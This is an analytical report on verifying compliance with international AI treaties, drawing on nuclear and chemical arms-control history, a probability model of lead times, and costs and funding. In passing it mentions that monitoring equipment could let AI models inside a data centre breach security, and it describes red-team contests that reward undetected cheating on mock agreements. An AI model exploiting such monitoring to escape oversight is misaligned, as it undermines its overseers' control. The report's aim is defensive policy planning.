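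On 19 December 1962, about two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Khrushchev thought more than three a year would amount to spying, and that Kennedy's officials disagreed among themselves about how many they needed.

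On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer and proposed leaving out underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for inspections, because countries could detect the other kinds of test from outside. Negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks and the three governments signed on 5 August, just over nine months after the crisis.

The crisis probably helped, but it was not the only cause. Fallout had already made people angry about nuclear testing, and the Nuclear Museum quotes two scholars who call the treaty "a direct response" to concern about environmental damage. Kennedy and British prime minister Harold Macmillan had also proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, more than a year before the crisis. Moscow rejected that proposal but accepted a similar one after the crisis.

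Khrushchev's offer of inspections lasted only about six and a half months. If seismologists had already been able to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes without visiting the site, the governments might have agreed on a full ban in that time. But America's military leaders would probably have opposed a full ban even with better instruments, since they supported the treaty only because Kennedy promised them an ambitious programme of underground tests.

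The partial ban also made a full one less urgent. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) argues that ending the most visible tests reduced public pressure for further agreements, and underground testing continued for three more decades. An AI treaty agreed in a hurry might similarly cover only what inspectors can then check, such as training at large declared sites. Voters and ministers might lose interest, and developers might move risky work elsewhere.

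Preparation for the comprehensive nuclear test ban began long before governments were ready to sign it. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts from both sides of the Cold War to plan an international exchange of seismic data. The group tested its plans in large trials that began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Governments opened formal negotiations in 1994 and completed the treaty in 1996, with a monitoring system based largely on this work. The end of the Cold War did more than any crisis to make governments ready to sign. Twenty years of technical preparation helped states agree on a ban but did not ensure that all of them would ratify it, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

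### How ready verification was for the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It was the first treaty to allow American inspectors on Soviet soil, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). Researchers disagree about how much of the verification was ready in advance.

Toivanen (2017), in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, finds that researchers had developed the treaty's verification methods before negotiators raised the subject. The methods were therefore available when the politics changed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), written for the US Congress, describes a much more hurried process:

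- **1980:** negotiations began, although American agencies had paid for little outside research on inspections.
- **Late 1983:** as the talks broke off, Sandia National Laboratories started studying how to monitor a missile factory's fence and gates.
- **Late 1986:** Sandia settled on a design, and the government asked for a full-scale demonstration within three months.
- **December 1987:** the two countries signed the treaty.
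- **By December 1989:** American engineers finished a radiation detector that could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25.

The two accounts are partly about different things. The general idea of inspections was much older, and the United States had run field tests of inspection methods from 1963 to 1970. In their 1983 study, Baker, Hart and Doherty had already worked out how inspectors could help monitor some of the Soviet missiles. But engineers had not yet built several of the devices, and they finished at least one after the signing. The laboratories managed largely because of modest earlier investments in basic research.

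No single crisis led to the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections for decades, and *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* attributes the change in Soviet policy to Mikhail Gorbachev's leadership. The amount of inspection also served a political purpose in the United States. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, complained that politicians had oversold inspections to a public that now regarded them as essential.

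The INF Treaty is therefore some evidence against the need for a long head start. The government gave Sandia three months to build a demonstration, and the treaty did not have to wait for every device. But a missile is much easier to recognise than a forbidden training run. The Office of Technology Assessment also thought earlier research might have helped the negotiators. It saw the same problem in talks on long-range missiles, where the Americans were not ready to propose a specific tag for mobile missiles until December 1989, well into the negotiations.

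### Nuclear accidents, chemical weapons and anthrax

States agreed on the convention on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and it took effect a month later. Chatham House attributes this speed partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gave governments an established place to negotiate. The convention also required little of them, because a state only has to tell others about an accident whose radiation could cross its borders, and other countries can detect such radiation for themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to set up their emergency hotline within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis for a similar reason, since it gave neither side access to the other's secrets. The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in 2026 also requires little of either side.

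The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurds with them in the town of Halabja in March 1988. The attacks made the danger obvious, but states did not sign the convention until almost five years after Halabja. The delay gave governments time to practise verification. In the 1990 financial year, the US Army provided $14.5 million for verification research that included trial inspections, tests of sampling methods and studies of how states might cheat. The finished treaty allowed inspections of chemical plants as well as military sites.

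The protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention had the opposite problem. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on rules for declarations and visits, and had a nearly complete text. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. That autumn, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Even after this biological attack, the American government did not drop its objections to the draft.

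The Baruch Plan failed after an even greater shock. In June 1946, ten months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed an international authority to control or inspect nearly all atomic energy work. The two sides could not agree on who should take the first risk. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs before any controls began, and the Americans insisted on controls first. The Soviet government also objected to the inspections and to having no veto over punishments for violations.

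### Agreements without a crisis

Countries have reached some agreements with little pressure from an emergency. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military activity on the continent and let countries inspect one another's bases. The United States was still using this right in 1983, when it visited four Soviet stations. Inspections were easy to accept because neither side had much to hide in Antarctica, which also limits what we can learn from the case about AI.

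The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests, is a better example. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974, but the United States did not ratify it until December 1990. In 1987 the two countries agreed to measure a nuclear test at each other's sites. The American team buried a cable near the Soviet device and timed how quickly the explosion crushed it, which gave an accurate estimate of the bomb's power. According to The Moscow Times (2018), the results led to new verification measures that allowed ratification. The experiment was not the only reason, since relations between the countries had also improved greatly by then.

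### Whether governments pay before a crisis

These cases suggest that governments sometimes fund verification without a crisis. The seismic experts started work in 1976 without one, and the US Army was paying for trial chemical inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. Governments are already spending a little on AI verification, including on the team that attacks Lucid Computing's test site.

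The history does support the weaker claim that substantial funding tends to arrive late. By 1989 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was legally responsible for coordinating verification research, had less than $500,000 a year for outside studies. Departments supporting current negotiations spent much more. The Defense Nuclear Agency's verification budget rose from about $35 million in 1990 to about $107 million in 1991, when several treaties were close to completion or had recently come into force.

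Research on detecting nuclear explosions was the main exception. The Department of Energy spent about $75 million on it in 1990, more than half of its verification budget, and American agencies had supported such research for many years. They also used it to learn about Soviet weapons, which they would have wanted to do even without a treaty. The record therefore suggests that governments can be moved to fund verification research by a crisis, by a negotiation they expect to succeed, or by a military use for the same technology. Only some AI verification research has a use outside a treaty.

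### How much could be ready in time

The quickest agreements give a rough idea of how little time engineers might have. This table compares three possible response windows with published lead-time estimates, assuming serious work starts on the day of the event.

| Length of window | Where the figure comes from | What might be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | From Chernobyl to the convention on nuclear accidents | Inspectors at closed data centres, and off-chip devices on the most optimistic estimate |
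| 9 months | From the Cuban Missile Crisis to the test ban | The same, perhaps with interviews and whistleblower programmes |
| 24 months | The period in which Birkland looks for an event's effects | The same, with tamper-evident enclosures and secure processors on existing hardware if development goes well |

New chips with stronger security would be ready within two years only on the most optimistic estimate, and chips with built-in FlexHEGs would take longer than that. So the worry that lead times may exceed the window is reasonable for chips, but less so for inspections.

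However, governments can keep improving a treaty's verification after they sign it, and the treaty can stay in force after public attention has faded. American engineers completed the INF radiation detector after the signing, and the chemical weapons inspectorate spent four years preparing for its first inspections. After an AI disaster, governments could close their largest data centres, let inspectors watch them, and reopen them as better verification devices became available.

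This plan would still need some early research, because governments would have to believe that the devices would eventually be built. Otherwise the closure would look permanent and companies would fight it from the start. Both sides would also have to trust each other to keep the data centres closed for years, at great expense. The INF parties had agreed on what the missing detector had to do and needed it for only one part of the treaty, but for AI, researchers have yet to show that several of the main methods work against a determined state.

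### What a few cases can show

Seven cases, chosen largely because they are well known, cannot show how often crises lead to treaties. Successful agreements are easy to find, while many near misses and abandoned proposals are not. It is also difficult to say what caused each result. The 1963 test ban followed a frightening crisis, eight years of proposals and a public campaign against fallout, and we can't test whether it would have happened if one of them had been missing.

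A few cases can still rule out general claims and show what is possible. The INF Treaty shows that intrusive inspections do not always need a crisis, and the anthrax attacks show that a crisis and a finished draft may not be enough. Khrushchev's offer shows that a government can briefly accept inspections and then change its mind. That one example is enough to support starting early if the claim is only that time *may* run out.

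Most differences between AI and these cases make the timing worse. The seismic experts of 1976 could spend twenty years preparing because underground explosions still shook the ground in much the same way in 1996. An AI violation may require far fewer chips after two years, so a slow negotiation could end with an agreement that inspectors can no longer check. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and lost little income by limiting tests, but private companies own most advanced AI and earn money from it. A severe enough AI disaster might also leave no working governments to negotiate.

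AI can now do part of the research, which could help. Governments could also switch off data centres while they negotiated. This might give engineers time that the test-ban negotiators did not have, but only if the same event frightened both governments.

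## Whether to start before the event: costs, benefits and order of work

A government deciding whether to pay for verification now does not know when, or whether, an acute risk event will come. It may waste the money by starting now or run out of time by waiting. In a simple probability model, the choice depends on the lead time (*L*), the response window (*W*) and how likely an event is.

### The chance of finishing in time

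Suppose events arrive at random at a constant rate of *h* a year. The chance that none has happened after *t* years is e<sup>−*ht*</sup>. At a rate of 0.2, the chance of an event in any one year is 18 per cent and the average wait is five years. At a rate of 0.5, the chance is 39 per cent and the average wait is two years.

If work starts on the day of the event, it finishes in time only when *L* ≤ *W*. If it starts today, it takes *L* years, and the window stays open until *W* years after the event. The work is therefore in time as long as no event happens in the first *L* − *W* years:

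chance of finishing in time = e<sup>−*h*(*L* − *W*)</sup>, when *L* > *W*

If the lead time is three years and the window is one year, a government that starts now will be ready in time only if the event is at least two years away. The chance of that is about 67 per cent if the event rate, *h*, is 0.2 per year and 37 per cent if it is 0.5. A government that waited for the event would always be too late. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured *h*. The next table keeps the one-year window and varies the lead time.

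| Lead time | Start now, *h* = 0.2 | Start in a year, *h* = 0.2 | Start now, *h* = 0.5 | Start in a year, *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 82% | 67% | 61% | 37% |
| 3 years | 67% | 55% | 37% | 22% |
| 5 years | 45% | 37% | 14% | 8% |

Delay most hurts projects that need only slightly more time than is available before the event. At a rate of 0.2, waiting a year lowers the chance of finishing before the event by 15 percentage points for a two-year project and 8 for a five-year project, because the five-year project would probably be late anyway.

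An early start also makes emergency money more useful. If governments could double the speed of the remaining work once an event happened, a three-year project that began today would need only one year before the event, and its chances of finishing in time would rise to 82 and 61 per cent. A three-year project that began on the day of the event would take 18 months even at double speed and miss the window.

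The model leaves out several factors. The risk of an event probably changes as AI improves. A second event might open a second window, which would help a government that began only after the first. Governments might also agree without a crisis, as they did on intermediate-range missiles. Finally, a treaty can use devices that engineers finish after the signing.

A more serious omission is the chance that work finished in time still fails, because the method doesn't work or governments don't agree to use it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may hinder verification before technical limits do.

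Suppose a project has a 67 per cent chance of finishing in time, a 50 per cent chance of working, and a 10 per cent chance of then producing an agreement that governments would not otherwise have reached. The combined chance is 3.4 per cent, so a programme costing $1 billion breaks even if the agreement would be worth about $30 billion. If the last probability is 1 per cent instead of 10, the agreement has to be worth about $300 billion. People who think advanced AI could cause human extinction will consider either figure small, while people who expect ordinary accidents may not. These probabilities are guesses, but the calculation helps show where people disagree, which is mostly about the size of the danger and whether governments would ever use the result.

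Better verification might make an agreement more likely. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and replied that he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. If that is his real reason, good evidence about China's data centres would matter to him.

### What early development could cost

Engineers may be harder to spare for verification work than money. Few people understand both AI chips and security, and those who do could instead be protecting model weights from theft.

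Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could also expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. A network tap that can check a cluster's work might let the tap's owner read private data, and a chip feature that can block a forbidden training run could be used to block a political opponent's permitted one. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing, vetting the taps and sensors thoroughly, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also note that better lie detection, which could help inspectors in interviews, would be easy to abuse. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty creates some routes to authoritarian control, although they think the present course creates more.

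Starting early makes this problem harder in one respect, because the devices may exist years before any treaty sets out who may use them and for what. A government could then use them for purposes their designers never intended.

Monitoring equipment can also make a data centre less secure. IFP points out that some verification mechanisms may give foreign attackers, disloyal employees or even the AI models inside new ways to breach its security. It therefore recommends separate facilities for testing verification and for protecting the most valuable models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that publishing verification research could also guide evaders. But keeping the methods secret would give a rival even less reason to trust the devices.

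Another danger is false assurance. Inspectors might correctly confirm that a model used less than the permitted amount of computing, but the model might still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat choosing the rules as a separate problem from checking compliance with them. A device might also pass every test in a friendly laboratory but fail when an intelligence agency tries to defeat it. A government that slowed its own AI development because it trusted the device could end up worse off than with no agreement.

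Early spending could also tie governments to one design before they know what a treaty will limit. Amodo, which builds verification hardware, says some tools can check several rules while others can check only one, and that it needs guidance from governments and companies on which rules matter most. IFP recommends funding several approaches at once. This costs more but reduces the risk that a change in how developers train AI makes the whole effort obsolete.

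### Whether resilience is the better investment

A sceptic could accept that AI is dangerous and still put other preparations first, above all societal resilience, the ability to withstand disruption and recover from it. On this view, the harm AI does will depend largely on how well people and organisations adapt, so a government should repair vulnerable software and prepare hospitals before it pays for verification devices that a rival may never accept.

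A country can make itself more resilient without a rival's consent, and better defences protect against accidents, criminals and states alike. They are useful whether an event comes next month or never. Limits on the leading American companies, by contrast, may gain little time, because Chinese models and models that anyone can download are only months behind.

IFP also proposes resilience measures, including $80 million a year for a system that looks for new pathogens in samples from travellers, wastewater and hospitals, and a three-year programme that would use AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. It argues that such measures could raise the level of risk at which governments need to slow AI development. Investments in resilience and verification partly support each other, because better defences could lower *h* in the model. If they halved the rate of acute events from 0.5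 to 0.25 a year, a three-year verification project would have a 61 per cent chance of finishing in time instead of 37 per cent.

Defences may not keep up with every threat from AI. IFP thinks biological attackers are held back mainly by a lack of knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders also need factories, equipment and stocks of medicine. Better hospitals or software would also do little about an AI system that its own developers could not control.

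IFP also worries about how governments will respond to a frightening event if they have no verification technology. International agreements would then have to rely on large-scale inspections or on closing data centres, and "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. Resilience might make such an event less likely, but it would not give negotiators a more precise option if one happened.

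A treaty could itself provide time to build resilience. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when states should relax a limit on AI training. One possible condition is progress in "preparedness", meaning both AI safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development. None of the earlier treaties he surveyed specified criteria for ending the whole agreement. Clear criteria might also reassure people who fear that emergency controls on computing would become permanent.

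There is a strong case for spending more on resilience, but it is only a weak argument against verification research. About 50 people work on verification. Even at $400,000 each a year, which is probably too high, they would cost $20 million in total, a quarter of what IFP wants for the pathogen system alone. The two efforts also need mostly different specialists, though they do compete for cybersecurity experts and politicians' attention. A government short of either might reasonably repair its own software first.

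### What to do first, with or without a treaty

The order of work depends partly on how long each project takes and what it would be useful for if no treaty comes. The lead times below draw on published estimates where they exist, and the last column is a judgement.

| Work | Lead time | Usefulness without a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips and their buyers | About 1 year | High, because they help to catch smugglers |
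| Intelligence on foreign data centres | Agencies can begin now | High, because governments want it anyway |
| Test clusters, prizes and trial attacks | Organisers can begin now | Medium, because they reveal flaws in commercial security |
| Secure data centres for model weights | Engineers can begin now, but protecting whole companies could take many years | High, because they make theft harder |
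| Power sensors, network taps and enclosures | Several months to 3 years | Medium, because cloud companies could check their customers |
| Mutually trusted data centre | Unknown, perhaps years | Low |
| Better security in leading AI chips | 2 to 8 years | Medium, because commercial customers want privacy |

Export checks are the easiest to justify. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. These would establish where a chip is, whether its user is legitimate and whether it is being used for prohibited work. The US export-control agency, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor a future AI agreement. China might object to a system that the United States introduced to keep chips away from it, so a treaty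 might reuse the methods and experience but not the equipment.

The RAND paper by Baker and colleagues lists eleven technical research tasks. Small teams with modest equipment could begin some of them, such as working out how much power a given AI workload should draw. Others, such as developing thoroughly examined, openly published designs for secure chips, need manufacturers. The paper also lists three general needs: funding, pilots and red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

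Under IFP's plan for the red-teaming, competing teams would each get a small cluster of AI chips, drawing less than a megawatt, and make mock agreements with one another. One agreement might allow them to run models but not train new ones. The organisers would pay teams for cheating undetected and for proving that another team had cheated. Judges would also study each design on paper first, because a trial attack would probably not reveal that somebody could blackmail an employee. IFP accepts that no contest would be as tough as an attack by a leading intelligence agency.

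Simpler prizes could reward anyone who solved a well-defined problem. IFP cites as a precedent ZPrize, a series of industry-funded contests to speed up zero-knowledge proofs. It paid out more than $4 million and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, with a best result of 150 times in one category. If a proof takes 1,000 times as long as the original work, even a 150-fold speed-up would leave it taking nearly seven times as long. That might be acceptable for samples of training but not for all of it.

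Companies could use verification among themselves before governments do. They might prove to one another that they had left dangerous virology data out of their training, a precaution that puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors take it too. Baker and colleagues see another domestic benefit. If the US government could check how foreign customers used American chips, it might replace sweeping export bans with narrower rules, and American companies could then sell more.

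The mutually trusted data centre proposed by Harack and colleagues has little use without an agreement, so governments may leave it until last, even though it could delay everything else. Governments could reduce that risk cheaply by settling the design, location and choice of equipment early and postponing construction. Harack and colleagues recommend introducing verification gradually and learning from each stage.

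Scher and colleagues take a similar approach in their draft treaty, despite its strict limits. They describe a version that moves gradually, in stages, from present conditions to the full agreement. Even under the full treaty, the parties would begin with inspections while developing tamper-resistant features for the chips, which would let them permit more work with fewer inspections.

### Research that both governments could trust

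Most of this work could produce a device that only one side trusts. IFP wants the US government involved from the start, partly to bring the leading companies together, but concedes that this could reduce foreign governments' confidence in the results. It puts speed ahead of international support, which may delay a device that both sides trust. If American engineers finished a device in two years and Chinese experts then spent three years examining it, the process would take five years. A joint project that took four years would finish sooner, even though building the device took longer.

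In a November 2026 paper on research that both countries could trust, Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation to explore the possibilities and limits of working together on verification. They then ask how to turn a broad aim into a concrete claim that somebody can check. The "human control" of AI that Xi has called for is too vague to inspect. Amodo gives examples of claims that are specific enough: that certain chips are only running finished models, that the model in use is one that passed particular tests, or that training follows an agreed set of code and data.

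Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. The first presumably covers inspections, the second mathematical certificates, and the third monitoring equipment in data centres. Having several approaches could help politically, because a state that refuses inspectors might accept a certificate.

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written by Dong and published by Tsinghua University, is another sign of Chinese interest in the proof-based approach. It argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong also favours tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Such proofs are still too expensive for large training runs. But her argument is close to the one American verification researchers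 make, which suggests that experts in the two countries could at least agree on what to test.

The AI dialogue between the American and Chinese governments would be an obvious place to begin. IFP suggests that they use it to discuss which verification technologies they would accept, and whether they would inspect each other or rely on a third party. It also suggests involving other countries' AI institutes, because American and Chinese companies use large amounts of computing abroad, which a treaty covering only data centres in the United States and China would miss.

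### Who pays, and what a serious effort would cost

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed an international fund for verification research. Their statement, which appeared in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, also suggested that an international body could make market access depend on meeting safety standards. Verification researchers now draw on several smaller sources of funding, and much of that money is for related subjects.

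| Source | Amount | How much of it concerns treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| Investors in Lucid Computing | $13 million | Some, alongside commercial products |
| British government agency ARIA | Nearly £50 million for a wider initiative | Little directly |
| Donors to the research organisation FAR.AI | More than $30 million | Part of one new division's work |
| General AI safety funders | $100 million planned by one, $20–40 million by another | Unknown |

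Lucid Computing, which runs one of the pilot sites, had fifteen people when it raised its money in November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). It sells proof of where an AI model ran, which matters to customers whose data must stay in a particular region. IFP argues that most verification technology is too far from the market for industry to develop alone. Lucid's funding shows that investors will pay for the parts with commercial uses, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a state that owns the chips.

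The British programme, described in *ARIA Scaling Trust*, offers £200,000 to £2 million for projects that help AI agents negotiate with and verify one another. According to the same source, its test arena should open in early 2027. Amodo is one of the firms building it, so some of the experience may carry over to treaty work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a new team that will work on checking developers' safety claims, but the same money also pays for other research, including work on robustness and deception. The largest sums appear in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which reports that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million this year and that SFF plans to give $20–40 million, but does not show how much of either sum will go to verification.

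The American government could spend far more. OpenAI's Sam Altman has talked with the White House about building tools to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), though talks don't commit the government to any spending. IFP wants the defence research agency DARPA to build complete prototypes, as its predecessor did in the 1960s with Project Vela, which developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests. It also points to $1.5 billion that the National Science Foundation has already set aside over ten years for a new kind of research organisation. Verification projects could compete for that money without a new vote in Congress.

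Harack and colleagues' forecast that states could verify rules on data-centre computing depends on five years of "serious effort", to which they attach no price. A rough budget is possible:

- **Staff:** 200 specialists at $400,000 a year each would cost $400 million over five years. Scher and Thiergart used 200 experts working for a year as the upper limit for making a single "medium" mechanism feasible.
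- **Test hardware:** an ideal cluster for prototypes costs tens of millions of dollars, say $30 million.
- **A secure data centre:** RAND estimates, which IFP cites, are $37–50 million for a small demonstration and $277–345 million for a full-sized facility. That facility would protect models from theft, so a mutually trusted one might cost more.

The total with the full-sized facility is between $700 million and $800 million, excluding the cost of installing devices around the world. That is about a quarter of the 2025 price of 100,000 H100s. At its present $20 million a year, the field would spend $100 million over five years, roughly one-seventh as much. By this estimate, the five years in the forecast have not really begun, because today's work falls well short of the effort the forecast assumes.

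A government or a few large companies could close the funding gap within one budget cycle. Finding another 150 people who know enough about chips, cryptography or inspections would take longer, and many of the best candidates already work for AI companies.
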